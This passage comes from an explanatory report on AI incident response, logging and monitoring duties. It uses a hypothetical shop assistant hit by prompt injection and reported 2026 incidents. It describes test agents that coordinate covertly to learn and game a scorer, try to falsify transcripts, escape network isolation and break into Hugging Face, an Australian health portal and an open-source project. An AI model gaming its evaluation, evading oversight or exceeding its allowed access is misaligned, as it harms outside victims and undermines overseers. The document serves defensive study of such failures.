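A policy helps only if somebody reads the reports. Langflow's developers took 13 days and several reminders to acknowledge the report, and then added a fix the same day. One of them told the researcher that the security process was new to them. Reports about AI systems are also harder to confirm, because an attack may work only one time in 50. A company that tries it once and sees nothing could wrongly dismiss the report. The policy should ask reporters for the full input, the date and the number of attempts.

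### Patching now or testing first

A patch can break the system it protects, which is why many companies test patches before installing them. Whether to wait depends mainly on how likely an attack is in the meantime. Suppose the shop needs five days to test a patch, a break-in would cost £200,000, and an untested patch has a one in ten chance of causing an outage that costs £5,000. Hurrying then has an expected cost of £500. If *p* is the chance of a break-in on each day of waiting, and *p* is small, waiting costs about

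5 × *p* × £200,000 = £1,000,000 × *p*.

The two costs are equal when *p* is 0.05%, or one in 2,000 a day. *p* was surely higher for a Langflow server on the open internet in late March 2026, since automated scanners were already looking for such servers. It may be much lower for a tool that only three employees can reach.

US policy now makes a similar distinction. CISA (2026) issued a directive on 10 June that requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer lower-risk ones. Inside Privacy reports that CISA cited AI's effect on the number of flaws found and the time available to fix them. The tightest deadline is three days. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) explains that it applies when a flaw is in CISA's catalogue, is on a publicly exposed device, gives an attacker total control and allows automated attacks. Agencies must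 meet the deadlines from 7 December 2026. They must also check whether an intruder got in before the flaw was fixed, according to CyberScoop.

Such a deadline would not have protected Langflow's users. CISA listed the flaw a week after the first recorded attack, so a deadline three days later would have fallen ten days after that attack. No official release had fixed the flaw by then, and the directive does not cover flaws without a patch. CISA's catalogue is also incomplete by VulnCheck's standards. It includes only six of the 12 Langflow flaws that Reiter and colleagues list, and it added one of those six 157 days after VulnCheck did. VulnCheck sells this kind of information, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap, but an operator that waits for CISA's list may act too late.

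Temporary shielding gives an operator time to test a patch. For Langflow, Sysdig advised users to block the vulnerable address or turn off public chatbots until they could update. LiteLLM's developers suggested a settings change for anyone who could not upgrade at once. The shop could apply such a measure within the hour, test the patch on a copy of the assistant, and then install it. The test should check both that the patch stops the attack and that the assistant still works.

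A patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside. An intruder entered one of VulnCheck's Langflow decoys on 22 April 2026 through the flaw that the developers had fixed in 2025. The intruder switched off the server's audit logging on 10 June and was still active on 25 June. Updating Langflow in May would have fixed the flaw but left the intruder's other programs running. Stolen keys also keep working after a patch, so Sysdig advised operators of exposed servers to replace their keys.

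### When the flaw is in the model

An engineer can fix a flaw in a program by changing particular lines, then run the old attack again to confirm that it fails. Because a model has no line that contains the flaw, its developer has to collect examples of the attack with the right responses and train the model further. This training changes many weights at once and may alter answers unrelated to the attack, so the developer must then test the whole model again.

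Retraining is also less certain to fix a flaw than a software patch, because the model may learn to resist the training examples but not a new wording of the same trick. If retraining lowers an attack's success rate from 20% to 2% per attempt, an attacker who can try 50 times still has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If poisoned training data caused the flaw, the developer also has to find the bad examples, and may have to train again from an earlier version of the model.

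The shop can't retrain its rented model, so it has to wait for the provider. ETSI requires developers to plan for security risks that they cannot fix with an update, and to tell operators about threats that they cannot resolve. Operators must then tell their users.

In the meantime, the shop can limit what a misled model can do. It could restrict the email tool to the address on the customer's account, so that the model no longer chooses the recipient. The intruder's paragraph might still have misled the model in March, but the order details would have gone to the customer herself. With this restriction, she could no longer ask the assistant to send her receipt to her husband, and would have to forward it.

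## From alert to containment, investigation and notification

On 25 March an analyst at the furniture shop read the alert about the intruder's address and closed it, and the emails continued for another 16 days. An operator that takes an alert seriously has to assess it, escalate it to someone with the power to act, contain the damage, preserve the evidence, reconstruct what happened, restore the system and notify the people affected. These steps overlap. For example, the shop may have to warn customers before it knows how the intruder got in.

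### The steps after an alert

To judge the alert, the analyst has to find out whether the address belongs to a delivery firm. Calling the firm on the number in its contract would take five minutes. Asking the assistant why it sent the emails would be quicker but much less reliable, because the model would give a plausible explanation whether or not it was true. Rerunning a conversation may not settle the question either, because the model's answers vary. If the shop reran one 20 times and the assistant never sent an email, the chance of an email in any one run could still be as high as 14% (0.86²⁰ is about 5%).

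Escalation is harder with AI systems because the evidence tends to be split between teams. The security team may see an odd network connection while the team that runs the model sees odd behaviour, and both may fail to recognise an incident. After July 2026, OpenAI concluded that its agents' behaviour did not always fit its categories of safety and security incidents. It is now defining which behaviours staff must escalate and who has the authority to pause a system.

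Containing a compromised agent means taking away its access, since a model that follows an intruder's instructions may ignore an order to stop. The shop can revoke the assistant's mail credentials and leave the rest of it running, but only if the assistant has its own mail account. If it shares one with the warehouse software, revoking the credentials also stops delivery notices, so staff will hesitate. Staff also have to end open sessions, cancel queued tasks and replace any key the agent could read.

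Staff should copy the intruder's paragraph before deleting it. The shop's manager didn't do this on 10 April, so her repair destroyed the best evidence in the case. Staff also need to save the system prompt, tool descriptions, filter settings and agent memory as they were at the time, and turn off automatic updates.

The model is the hardest part to preserve. A company with its own weights can store a copy, but the shop can only ask its provider to keep the dated version available. OpenAI moved the weights of the research model behind most of the July incident into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. As a result, Wijk and colleagues, who examined the incident from outside, could not run the model and had to reconstruct events from records alone. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't run it either.

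After testing the assistant against the intruder's paragraph, the shop should restore the assistant's permissions in stages, with the email tool last. Customers often need to be notified before this is finished, because they can only watch for fraudulent calls once they know about the leak. In the first notice, the shop should therefore say what it has and hasn't checked.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July 2026

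The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of hacking skill. The test ran in a research network that OpenAI had tried to isolate from the internet. Many of the agents were looking for ways to cheat, and they left each other messages on an internal server that supplied software packages. The table gives the main dates from OpenAI's technical report, with times in UTC.

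| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message on the package server |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the messages, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the package server |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace the activity to the hacking test and advise that it need not stop |
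| 5 July | After the server fails, staff discover the administrator access, take the server offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests with a rebuilt server |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses a break-in |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
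| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence of its agents' part and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

OpenAI took 69 days from the first message to recognise its part in the break-in. Missing alerts explain only some of that delay, because an internal team had already seen both the messages and the forbidden internet access by late May. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

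After the alert of 27 June, responders correctly traced the activity to the hacking test and saw that agents were exchanging messages through the package server, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI does not give the staff's reasoning, though such activity may have seemed normal in a test of hacking skill. Knowing the source did not make the activity harmless, as agents had gained administrator access the evening before. Nobody discovered this until 5 July.

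OpenAI states that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the message board or its significance, although responders had found it on 27 June. The company fixed the flaws it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. Within a day, agents were back on the internet, because the fixes had not stopped them from looking for other flaws.

Chain-of-thought monitoring, which uses software to check the reasoning a model writes as it works, was not running on these tests. OpenAI had concentrated it on internal coding work instead. The company estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate after studying this incident, and an alert would have helped only if staff had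 acted on it.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first detected the break-in, so detection could have taken up to about five days. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data were affected.

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations on 20 July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. Its investigators had also found the same storage account. The connection depended on records from both companies, which is a good reason for a victim to publish early even when it does not know who attacked it.

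Staff began stopping the tests five hours and 34 minutes after the alert of 19 July. Meanwhile, agents read OpenAI's stored secrets at 14:43 and created an administrator account at 16:48. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that staff should pause an activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an urgent alert from its chain-of-thought monitoring is false. The alert of 19 July came from a different tool, but the same rule would have required a pause by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

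Containment continued after the tests were stopped. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the main model's family by 23 July, and two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family. A company that runs many versions of a model needs an up-to-date list of them, or it may leave one running.

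### The UK AI Security Institute, 28 July 2026

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered an incident in one of its own hacking tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had deliberately given the agents internet access. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

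That hour is counted from the alert, which came about three days after the activity began on 25 July. AISI detected the traffic through its general security monitoring because it had no dedicated live monitoring for the test. Containment also came too late to prevent the most serious attempt, which failed because a human maintainer of the open-source project rejected the malicious code. AISI later identified 19 actions outside the test's limits in ten of the 122 runs.

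Two differences could explain why AISI stopped its tests so much faster than OpenAI. AISI had 122 runs, while Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. AISI's staff also found an attack on outsiders almost at once, which left little doubt. OpenAI's staff saw only activity inside their own network on 27 June and, at first, on 19 July.

The day of the week may also have mattered. AISI's alert came on a Tuesday morning. The two OpenAI alerts came on a Saturday and a Sunday, the second at 5:03 a.m. in San Francisco, where the company is based. AISI's staff could also have read about OpenAI's incident a week earlier and been more willing to stop.

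The published accounts are not detailed enough to establish how much each difference contributed. OpenAI has not described its weekend staffing or explained the advice of 27 June, and AISI has not said whether the July disclosure influenced its decision. It is also unclear how AISI would have handled an alert as ambiguous as OpenAI's first one. Both accounts are self-reported, and AISI was still agreeing the scope of an outside review with METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, when it published its account.

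### Australian health statistics

The Hugging Face incident prompted OpenAI to search its records of earlier training and tests for similar behaviour. It found that in June its agents had also accessed several Australian government websites in ways it had not intended. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that one agent's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The agent was supposed to use published statistics but gained access to non-public parts of a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

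Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (2026), Cable, Chiu and colleagues, including researchers from the lab Transluce, dated the attempts on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare from the public records of a web-scanning service. Times are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

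| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | An agent gets into the Medicare statistics portal |
| 20–21 June | Agents probe the health institute's website for weaknesses |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the Medicare access |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email in a daily check |
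| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach in New York |
| 28 September | OpenAI apologises |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the Medicare access and another 29 to report it. Services Australia had not detected it. Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

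OpenAI said it had spent the time between August and September "validating and investigating the facts". ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Albanese called the delay "way too long" and the use of a public mailbox unacceptable. OpenAI accepts in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better.

The mailbox caused only a day and a half of the delay, though the criticism of it is fair. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email, and Services Australia knew about it for most of that time. OpenAI's month of checking was by far the longest avoidable delay. If the company had sent a provisional warning in mid-August, Services Australia could have started searching its own logs while OpenAI continued its review.

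The month of checking also failed to produce an accurate notice. In its email, OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. But according to the fuller account that IT-Online reproduces, the model ran commands on the portal, wrote files and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI has found no evidence that its models accessed anyone's medical records, though this depends on how complete the records of the models' activity are.

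Some security researchers doubt that the agent needed to hack anything. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that archived code from the portal sent visitors to an entry point that required no login. The internal file names Albanese mentioned may have been visible in the same code, and the files written to the server may have been ordinary chart images. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether the episode was a hack in the normal sense.

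The archived code makes it less likely that the agent had to bypass a login, but it does not explain how the agent ran commands or retrieved credentials. OpenAI described those actions in more detail three days after the doubts appeared, and Services Australia had by then confirmed a vulnerability. The agent's activity log would probably settle the question, but neither OpenAI nor the government had released it by 25 September.

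The evidence about the other health bodies is weaker. OpenAI says that its agents failed to get past the health institute's access controls and that the material they downloaded appears to have been public. Cable and colleagues also found no sign of a successful attack there. However, Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) notes that agents had tried to register an account with the scanning service, which could have let them hide later scans from the public record. At Victoria's health department, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve aggregate survey statistics and settings. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this should have been accessible.

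The security company Asymmetric Security also spent 48 hours examining the public evidence. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) reports that some records were gone or inaccessible, so the investigators could not rule out access to sensitive data. Only OpenAI's records and the agencies' own logs could reduce this uncertainty.

### Six days with OpenAI's logs

Investigators can learn much more from private records, but even these leave gaps. Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face incident, but the first data were too limited, so they went back twice and spent six days there in total. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, OpenAI searched for agents that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were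 already in the first set. The additional data led the investigators to revise their report substantially.

The investigators established the scale of the incident and much of its course. About 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. The investigators concluded from the agents' written reasoning that the main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents that wanted to falsify their transcripts also seemed to be trying to fool the scorer, not human investigators.

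The exact timing was harder to establish because the transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions, though each timestamp would have taken up only a few bytes. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these times with the time and computing power available, so the investigators made their own estimates. They could therefore be fairly sure of the order of events within one transcript, but less sure which of two agents had acted first.

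The three investigators could not read all the evidence in six days, as many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They had AI agents search the transcripts, using about $400,000 worth of processing, and checked selected passages by hand. The search agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents in the transcripts. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators found no case of the model lying to them but could not rule this out.

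The investigators also could not rule out falsification subtler than the small tests they had found, or the successful deletion of messages from the board. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover some other questions, including the full extent of the security breach, the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and the quality of its response. OpenAI's own account is therefore the main evidence for the decisions of 27 June and 19 July. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each dataset. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

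### When to stop on incomplete evidence

OpenAI's staff and the shop's analyst both had to decide whether to act before anyone knew all the facts. They could have compared the harm of stopping a healthy system with the harm of leaving a compromised one running.

Let *p* be the chance that the compromise is real, *F* the cost of a stop, and *L* the extra loss if a real compromise continues until staff are certain. If they stop at once, they pay *F* whether or not the compromise is real. If they wait and it is real, they lose *L* and still have to stop the system, so the total is *F* + *L*. If they wait and it is a false alarm, they pay nothing. Stopping at once is therefore cheaper on average when *F* is less than *p*(*F* + *L*), which means

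*p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*).

Suppose the shop needs one day to be certain about the address. During that day the assistant would leak the details of 20 customers, at a cost of £200 each, so *L* is £4,000. The shop could turn off the email tool and have staff send the emails by hand for £200, or shut down the assistant entirely for £3,000.

| What the shop stops | False stop, *F* | Missed compromise, *L* | Stop if *p* is above |
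|---|---|---|---|
| Email tool | £200 | £4,000 | 4.8% |
| Whole assistant | £3,000 | £4,000 | 43% |
| Whole assistant, if an intruder could copy the full customer list | £3,000 | £200,000 | 1.5% |

If one in ten past alerts of this kind was real, *p* starts at 10%. The shop should then turn off the email tool but leave the rest of the assistant running. A separate switch for each tool is worth building because stopping one tool disrupts less than stopping the whole assistant, so much weaker evidence can justify it.

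A quick check can change the decision. Suppose the shop has a list of approved delivery firms that includes 90% of the harmless addresses that trigger alerts but only 5% of the malicious ones. If the analyst looks for the address and it isn't there, the chance of a real compromise becomes

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 51%.

If the shop cannot turn off the email tool alone, it should now shut down the whole assistant. The analyst could reasonably make this check before stopping anything, because half an hour's delay would cost about £83 if the compromise were real, or about £8 on average at a 10% chance of compromise. If the intruder might copy the full customer list within minutes, the shop should stop the assistant first and check afterwards.

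The rule also suggests what may have gone wrong at OpenAI on 27 June. Staff already knew that agents were misusing the package server, so the probability that the problem was real, *p*, was high. Continuing made sense only if further misuse would do almost no harm, meaning that *L* was very low. Staff may have believed this because the network was supposed to be isolated, in which case they underestimated *L*.

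Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the person on call doesn't have to estimate the possible harm. If "conclusively" means 99% sure that an alert is false, staff must pause whenever *p*, the probability that the alert is real, is above 1%. This is worthwhile on average if a missed compromise does at least 99 times as much harm as a pause, which is easy to believe when an agent might break into another company.

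With such a low threshold, most stops will be false alarms, so each one needs to be short. At two false alerts a day, day-long stops would keep the shop's email tool off permanently, while half-hour stops would keep it off for about an hour a day. When the half hour ends, the analyst should apply the rule again with the new evidence and keep the tool off if nobody can explain the address.

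## Who is responsible for logging and monitoring, in organisations and in law

A half-hour rule works only if someone on duty can read the right log and is allowed to switch off the email tool. On 8 April, a colleague at the furniture shop understood the intrusion but lacked permission to stop it, and the manager with permission was away. The shop also depends on outside companies whose records it can't see. The law assigns only some of the responsibilities, so the shop has to decide in advance who handles the rest.

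### Four parties and four tasks

The table shows one sensible division of the work for the shop's assistant.

| Party | Records | Reads | Can stop | Notifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of the model | Model calls and model versions | Signs of abuse across its customers | The shop's access to the model | The shop |
| Deployer (the shop's assistant team) | Questions, retrievals, tool calls, approvals and edits | Answer quality and unusual actions | Any tool, or the whole assistant | Customers and the data protection authority |
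| Hosting company | Server activity and administrative actions | The health of its own equipment | The servers | The shop |
| Security team | Copies of the logs, and how staff handled each alert | Alerts | Whatever managers have authorised it to stop | The assistant team and the managers |

Only the shop can judge whether an action was legitimate. The provider receives the intruder's paragraph with the rest of the text but can't tell that nobody at the shop approved it, and the hosting company sees a server working normally.

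A monitoring task can be left unassigned even when every company fulfils its contract. Suppose the agency that built the shop's assistant had a contract that ended at launch. The provider's terms make customers responsible for monitoring their own applications, and the hosting company agrees to look after its own machines. The shop pays an outside security firm to monitor "servers, laptops and network" under a contract older than the assistant, so nobody has agreed to read the assistant's tool-call log.

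The shop can find such gaps by listing the events it cares about and writing down who handles each of the four tasks for each event. A blank is an obvious problem, but two names can be just as bad if each person assumes the other is doing the work. The contracts should also give a phone number that someone answers at night, a deadline for handing over records, and a promise to preserve the model version during an investigation.

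Responsibility can also fall on a company that lacks the information to exercise it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines recruitment software built around another company's language model. Under EU law, the company that builds the software is responsible for its final compliance, but it may need technical details that only the model's developer has. The deployer then has trouble overseeing a system that its supplier can't fully explain. The researchers worked with one bank and analysed legal texts, so they identified a risk but didn't measure how often it causes trouble.

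### What practitioners told NIST

Specialists have not agreed on an answer either. Rao and colleagues list "Who is responsible for monitoring?" among the open questions from three workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025. One had 33 participants from federal agencies, another 26 outside experts, and the third 157 people, including model developers, deployers, testers and academics. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers and sorted their findings into six kinds of monitoring. The examples in the last column apply these to the shop.

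| Kind of monitoring | Question | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of correct answers about returns |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Response times and failed requests |
| Human factors | Is it clear and useful to people? | Customers who give up and telephone instead |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Emails to unfamiliar addresses |
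| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Age of the oldest surviving log |
| Large-scale impacts | What are its wider effects? | Little that one shop could measure |

Each kind of monitoring needs an owner, and the owners have to talk to each other. In March the assistant was still answering questions about returns correctly, so someone monitoring only functionality would have reported no problems.

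Participants complained that there were no agreed standards for monitoring and that it was often unclear what to measure. Several mentioned the cost, which rises when a person has to review results or an agent works on long tasks. Organisations also struggled to hire qualified people and train existing staff. One participant warned that a shortage of experts could lead to "blind spots and overconfidence", which seems right, since a team that doesn't know what to look for will usually miss problems.

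Participants also said that suppliers had little reason to build monitoring unless customers would pay for it, and that companies had little reason to report incidents. They worried about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once it is used as a target. For example, if the shop judged its analysts by how many alerts they closed, the analysts would have a reason to close doubtful ones quickly.

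Some organisations had no plan for handling the anomalies they found. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" At the shop, nobody could answer this until the manager returned.

These findings show what specialists worry about, but not how many organisations have each problem. NIST invited the experts to the two smaller workshops, staff took notes instead of recording the discussions, and the literature review ended in June 2025. The researchers also give limited advice because they set out to document problems rather than assign duties.

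### "Shall log" but "should analyse"

ETSI's December 2025 standard on AI security uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It requires that system operators "shall log system and user actions" to support compliance, investigations and the repair of weaknesses. System operators include deployers and the contractors who install or maintain AI systems for them. The standard only recommends that operators "should analyse their logs" to detect anomalies, breaches and unexpected behaviour. It also recommends, but does not require, monitoring a model's performance over time.

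The shop could therefore log every tool call, never read the logs, and still meet the logging requirement. It would have evidence after a customer complained, but the standard doesn't require anyone to check the logs before then. ETSI also doesn't set a minimum retention period for these logs or specify which fields they must contain.

Other requirements make it harder to ignore the logs completely. Operators have to manage security risks and apply controls, taking cost into account, so a risk assessment might make log analysis necessary. They also have to create, test and maintain an incident management plan. A realistic test would involve reading the logs, though a company might try to satisfy the requirement by just talking through the plan.

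ETSI gives no reason for making log analysis optional. A strict duty would be hard to word, because a shop with two alerts a day and a bank with thousands need different methods. But a standard could let each operator choose its method and still require it to name a person who reads the logs and to prove once a year that a planted test event reaches that person.

The standard treats changes to instructions in a similar way. Developers "shall" create an audit trail for the management of models, datasets and prompts, but only "should" have an audit log of changes to system prompts. The shop may count as a developer as well as an operator, because ETSI's definition of a developer includes anyone who adapts an AI system. The shop would be unwise to rely on the weaker wording, since a general history of its prompts might not show who made a particular edit.

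ETSI's definition of an operator can cover both the shop and the agency that installed its assistant, so their contract has to divide the work between them. The standard recommends that contracts with cloud companies support its requirements, and that developers and operators agree in contracts with users how they will help during an incident. A company that follows only the mandatory parts of the standard could leave both out of its contracts.

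### The EU AI Act's duties

The EU's AI Act requires some companies to analyse the data they collect, but only for high-risk systems. These include AI safety components in products such as medical devices and lifts, and many systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit and policing. The shop's customer assistant is in neither group. If the shop had a branch in Dublin and bought a program to rank job applicants there, that program would be high-risk. Its maker would be the provider and the shop would be the deployer.

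| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its life |
| 19 | Provider | Keep automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and keep logs under its control for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan |
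| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities |

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a deployer has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it has to stop using it and inform the provider and the relevant authority. According to *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a teaching text on data protection law, deployers also report serious incidents to the provider, which then has to reduce the chance of a repeat.

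The words "under its control" can leave it unclear who must keep the logs. If the program runs on a server that the provider configured and the shop rents, each may believe that the other controls the logs. The hosting company might then delete them after 30 days under its ordinary settings. The contract should name the party responsible for keeping them.

The Act defines serious incidents by their results, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 does not require anyone to report an intrusion that staff stop before it causes any of these, so other users of the same program may never hear about the weakness it exploited.

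The time limit for reporting depends on the incident's severity and ranges from two to 15 days, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025). The ordinary limit is 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, but it is ten days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider can send an incomplete report first. Before it informs the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. The shop's manager made a similar change on 10 April when she deleted the intruder's paragraph without copying it.

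### Which dates now apply

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules. The delay is now law under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. According to its preamble, technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The draft European logging standard, for example, is not due for publication until May 2027.

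Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, so companies should not plan on a further extension.

The start date for Articles 72 and 73 is less clear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026. The Omnibus delays three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, but Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore treats both articles as having applied since August to AI in most of the regulated products. On that reading, the Omnibus brought the duties forward,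 because the original Act had postponed all obligations for these products until August 2027.

Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, reads the law differently. Its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* give December 2027 and August 2028 as the starting dates for incident reporting too.

The later dates seem more plausible because the rules that define a high-risk system are in one of the delayed sections. The Omnibus also exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk chapter takes effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. It would be odd to require a provider to report incidents now under an Act that may never apply to its system. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plans that Article 72 requires. But the text does not explicitly settle the question, so a provider that learns of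 a serious incident today would be wise to report it.

The exemption may matter more than the delay. If the maker of the recruitment program lawfully sells one copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without automatic logs, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. AI products change often, which should limit the exemption, but a company could argue that a new version of the underlying model is only routine maintenance.

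The Commission's guidance on reporting serious AI incidents is also unfinished. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* still lists the final version as unpublished. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) says the reporting duty should help detect risks early and enable quick action.

If one company makes both the model and the high-risk system, it will usually report to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. The Omnibus lets the office order a company to keep data and documents needed for an investigation. Such an order could stop the company from deleting evidence on schedule, but only if the office learns of the incident before the logs are deleted.

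### Other reporting deadlines

Several other laws can apply sooner. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of software and connected devices, has required manufacturers to report certain problems since 11 September 2026. California's law on the largest AI models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Who reports | What | Deadline after learning of it |
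|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and devices sold in the EU | Flaws that attackers are using, and severe security incidents | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 |
| EU and UK data protection law | Organisations responsible for personal data | Breaches likely to put people at risk | 72 hours to the authority; affected people without undue delay if the risk is high |
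| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a company that sells an AI gateway in the EU must send a warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in it, and more detail within 72 hours. It must send a final report on the flaw within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the more detailed notice. From December 2027, the Act will also require products to record and monitor relevant internal activity, such as access to data. Users must be able to opt out of this, so a deployer could buy a compliant product and still have no log.

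Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, stealing or altering a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Neither state law would cover the shop. American companies of its size are more likely to fall under the laws on stolen personal data, which all 50 states have.

The data protection deadline is the important one for the shop. On 8 April its staff worked out what had happened, so they had until 11 April to tell the authority. The manager returned on 10 April, so if nobody else could approve the notice, she had about a day to do so.

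All these deadlines start when someone learns of the problem, which creates a poor incentive. The intrusion lasted 37 days before the shop recognised it, and none of that time counted towards the 72 hours. A company that never reads its logs could go for months without any deadline starting. Data protection law partly corrects this, because it also requires suitable security measures, and *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System* notes that inadequate organisational measures can be a breach in themselves. An authority must still discover the failure before it can act.

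### What surveys show about practice

There is little evidence of what organisations do in practice. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* covered 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. Of these, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of that group lacked proper access controls for AI. Another 8% did not know whether anyone had breached their AI systems. Of all 600, 63% had no AI policy or were still writing one.

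The 97% figure is based on only about 78 organisations (13% of 600). IBM also gave no matching figure for organisations whose AI had not been breached. If nearly all of them lacked the same controls, the controls might have made little difference. IBM sells security and AI governance products, so it benefits from alarming results. The most relevant figure here is the 8% who did not know, because better records might have given them an answer.

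The British government has no product to sell, and its survey covers businesses whether or not they have had a breach. The survey's figures imply that only about 7% of all businesses were at least considering AI and had security practices for it. Neither survey measured whether anyone reads an AI system's logs, or how long a planted attack would go unnoticed.

### The case against records that nobody reads

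Critics can argue that logging rules produce paperwork instead of security. An inspector can easily check that a log exists, but checking that someone understands it is much harder. A manager who sees that logging is switched on may assume that the assistant is safe. The company also pays for storage and keeps customers' private messages in one more place that a thief could reach. One participant in the NIST workshops asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures were so common.

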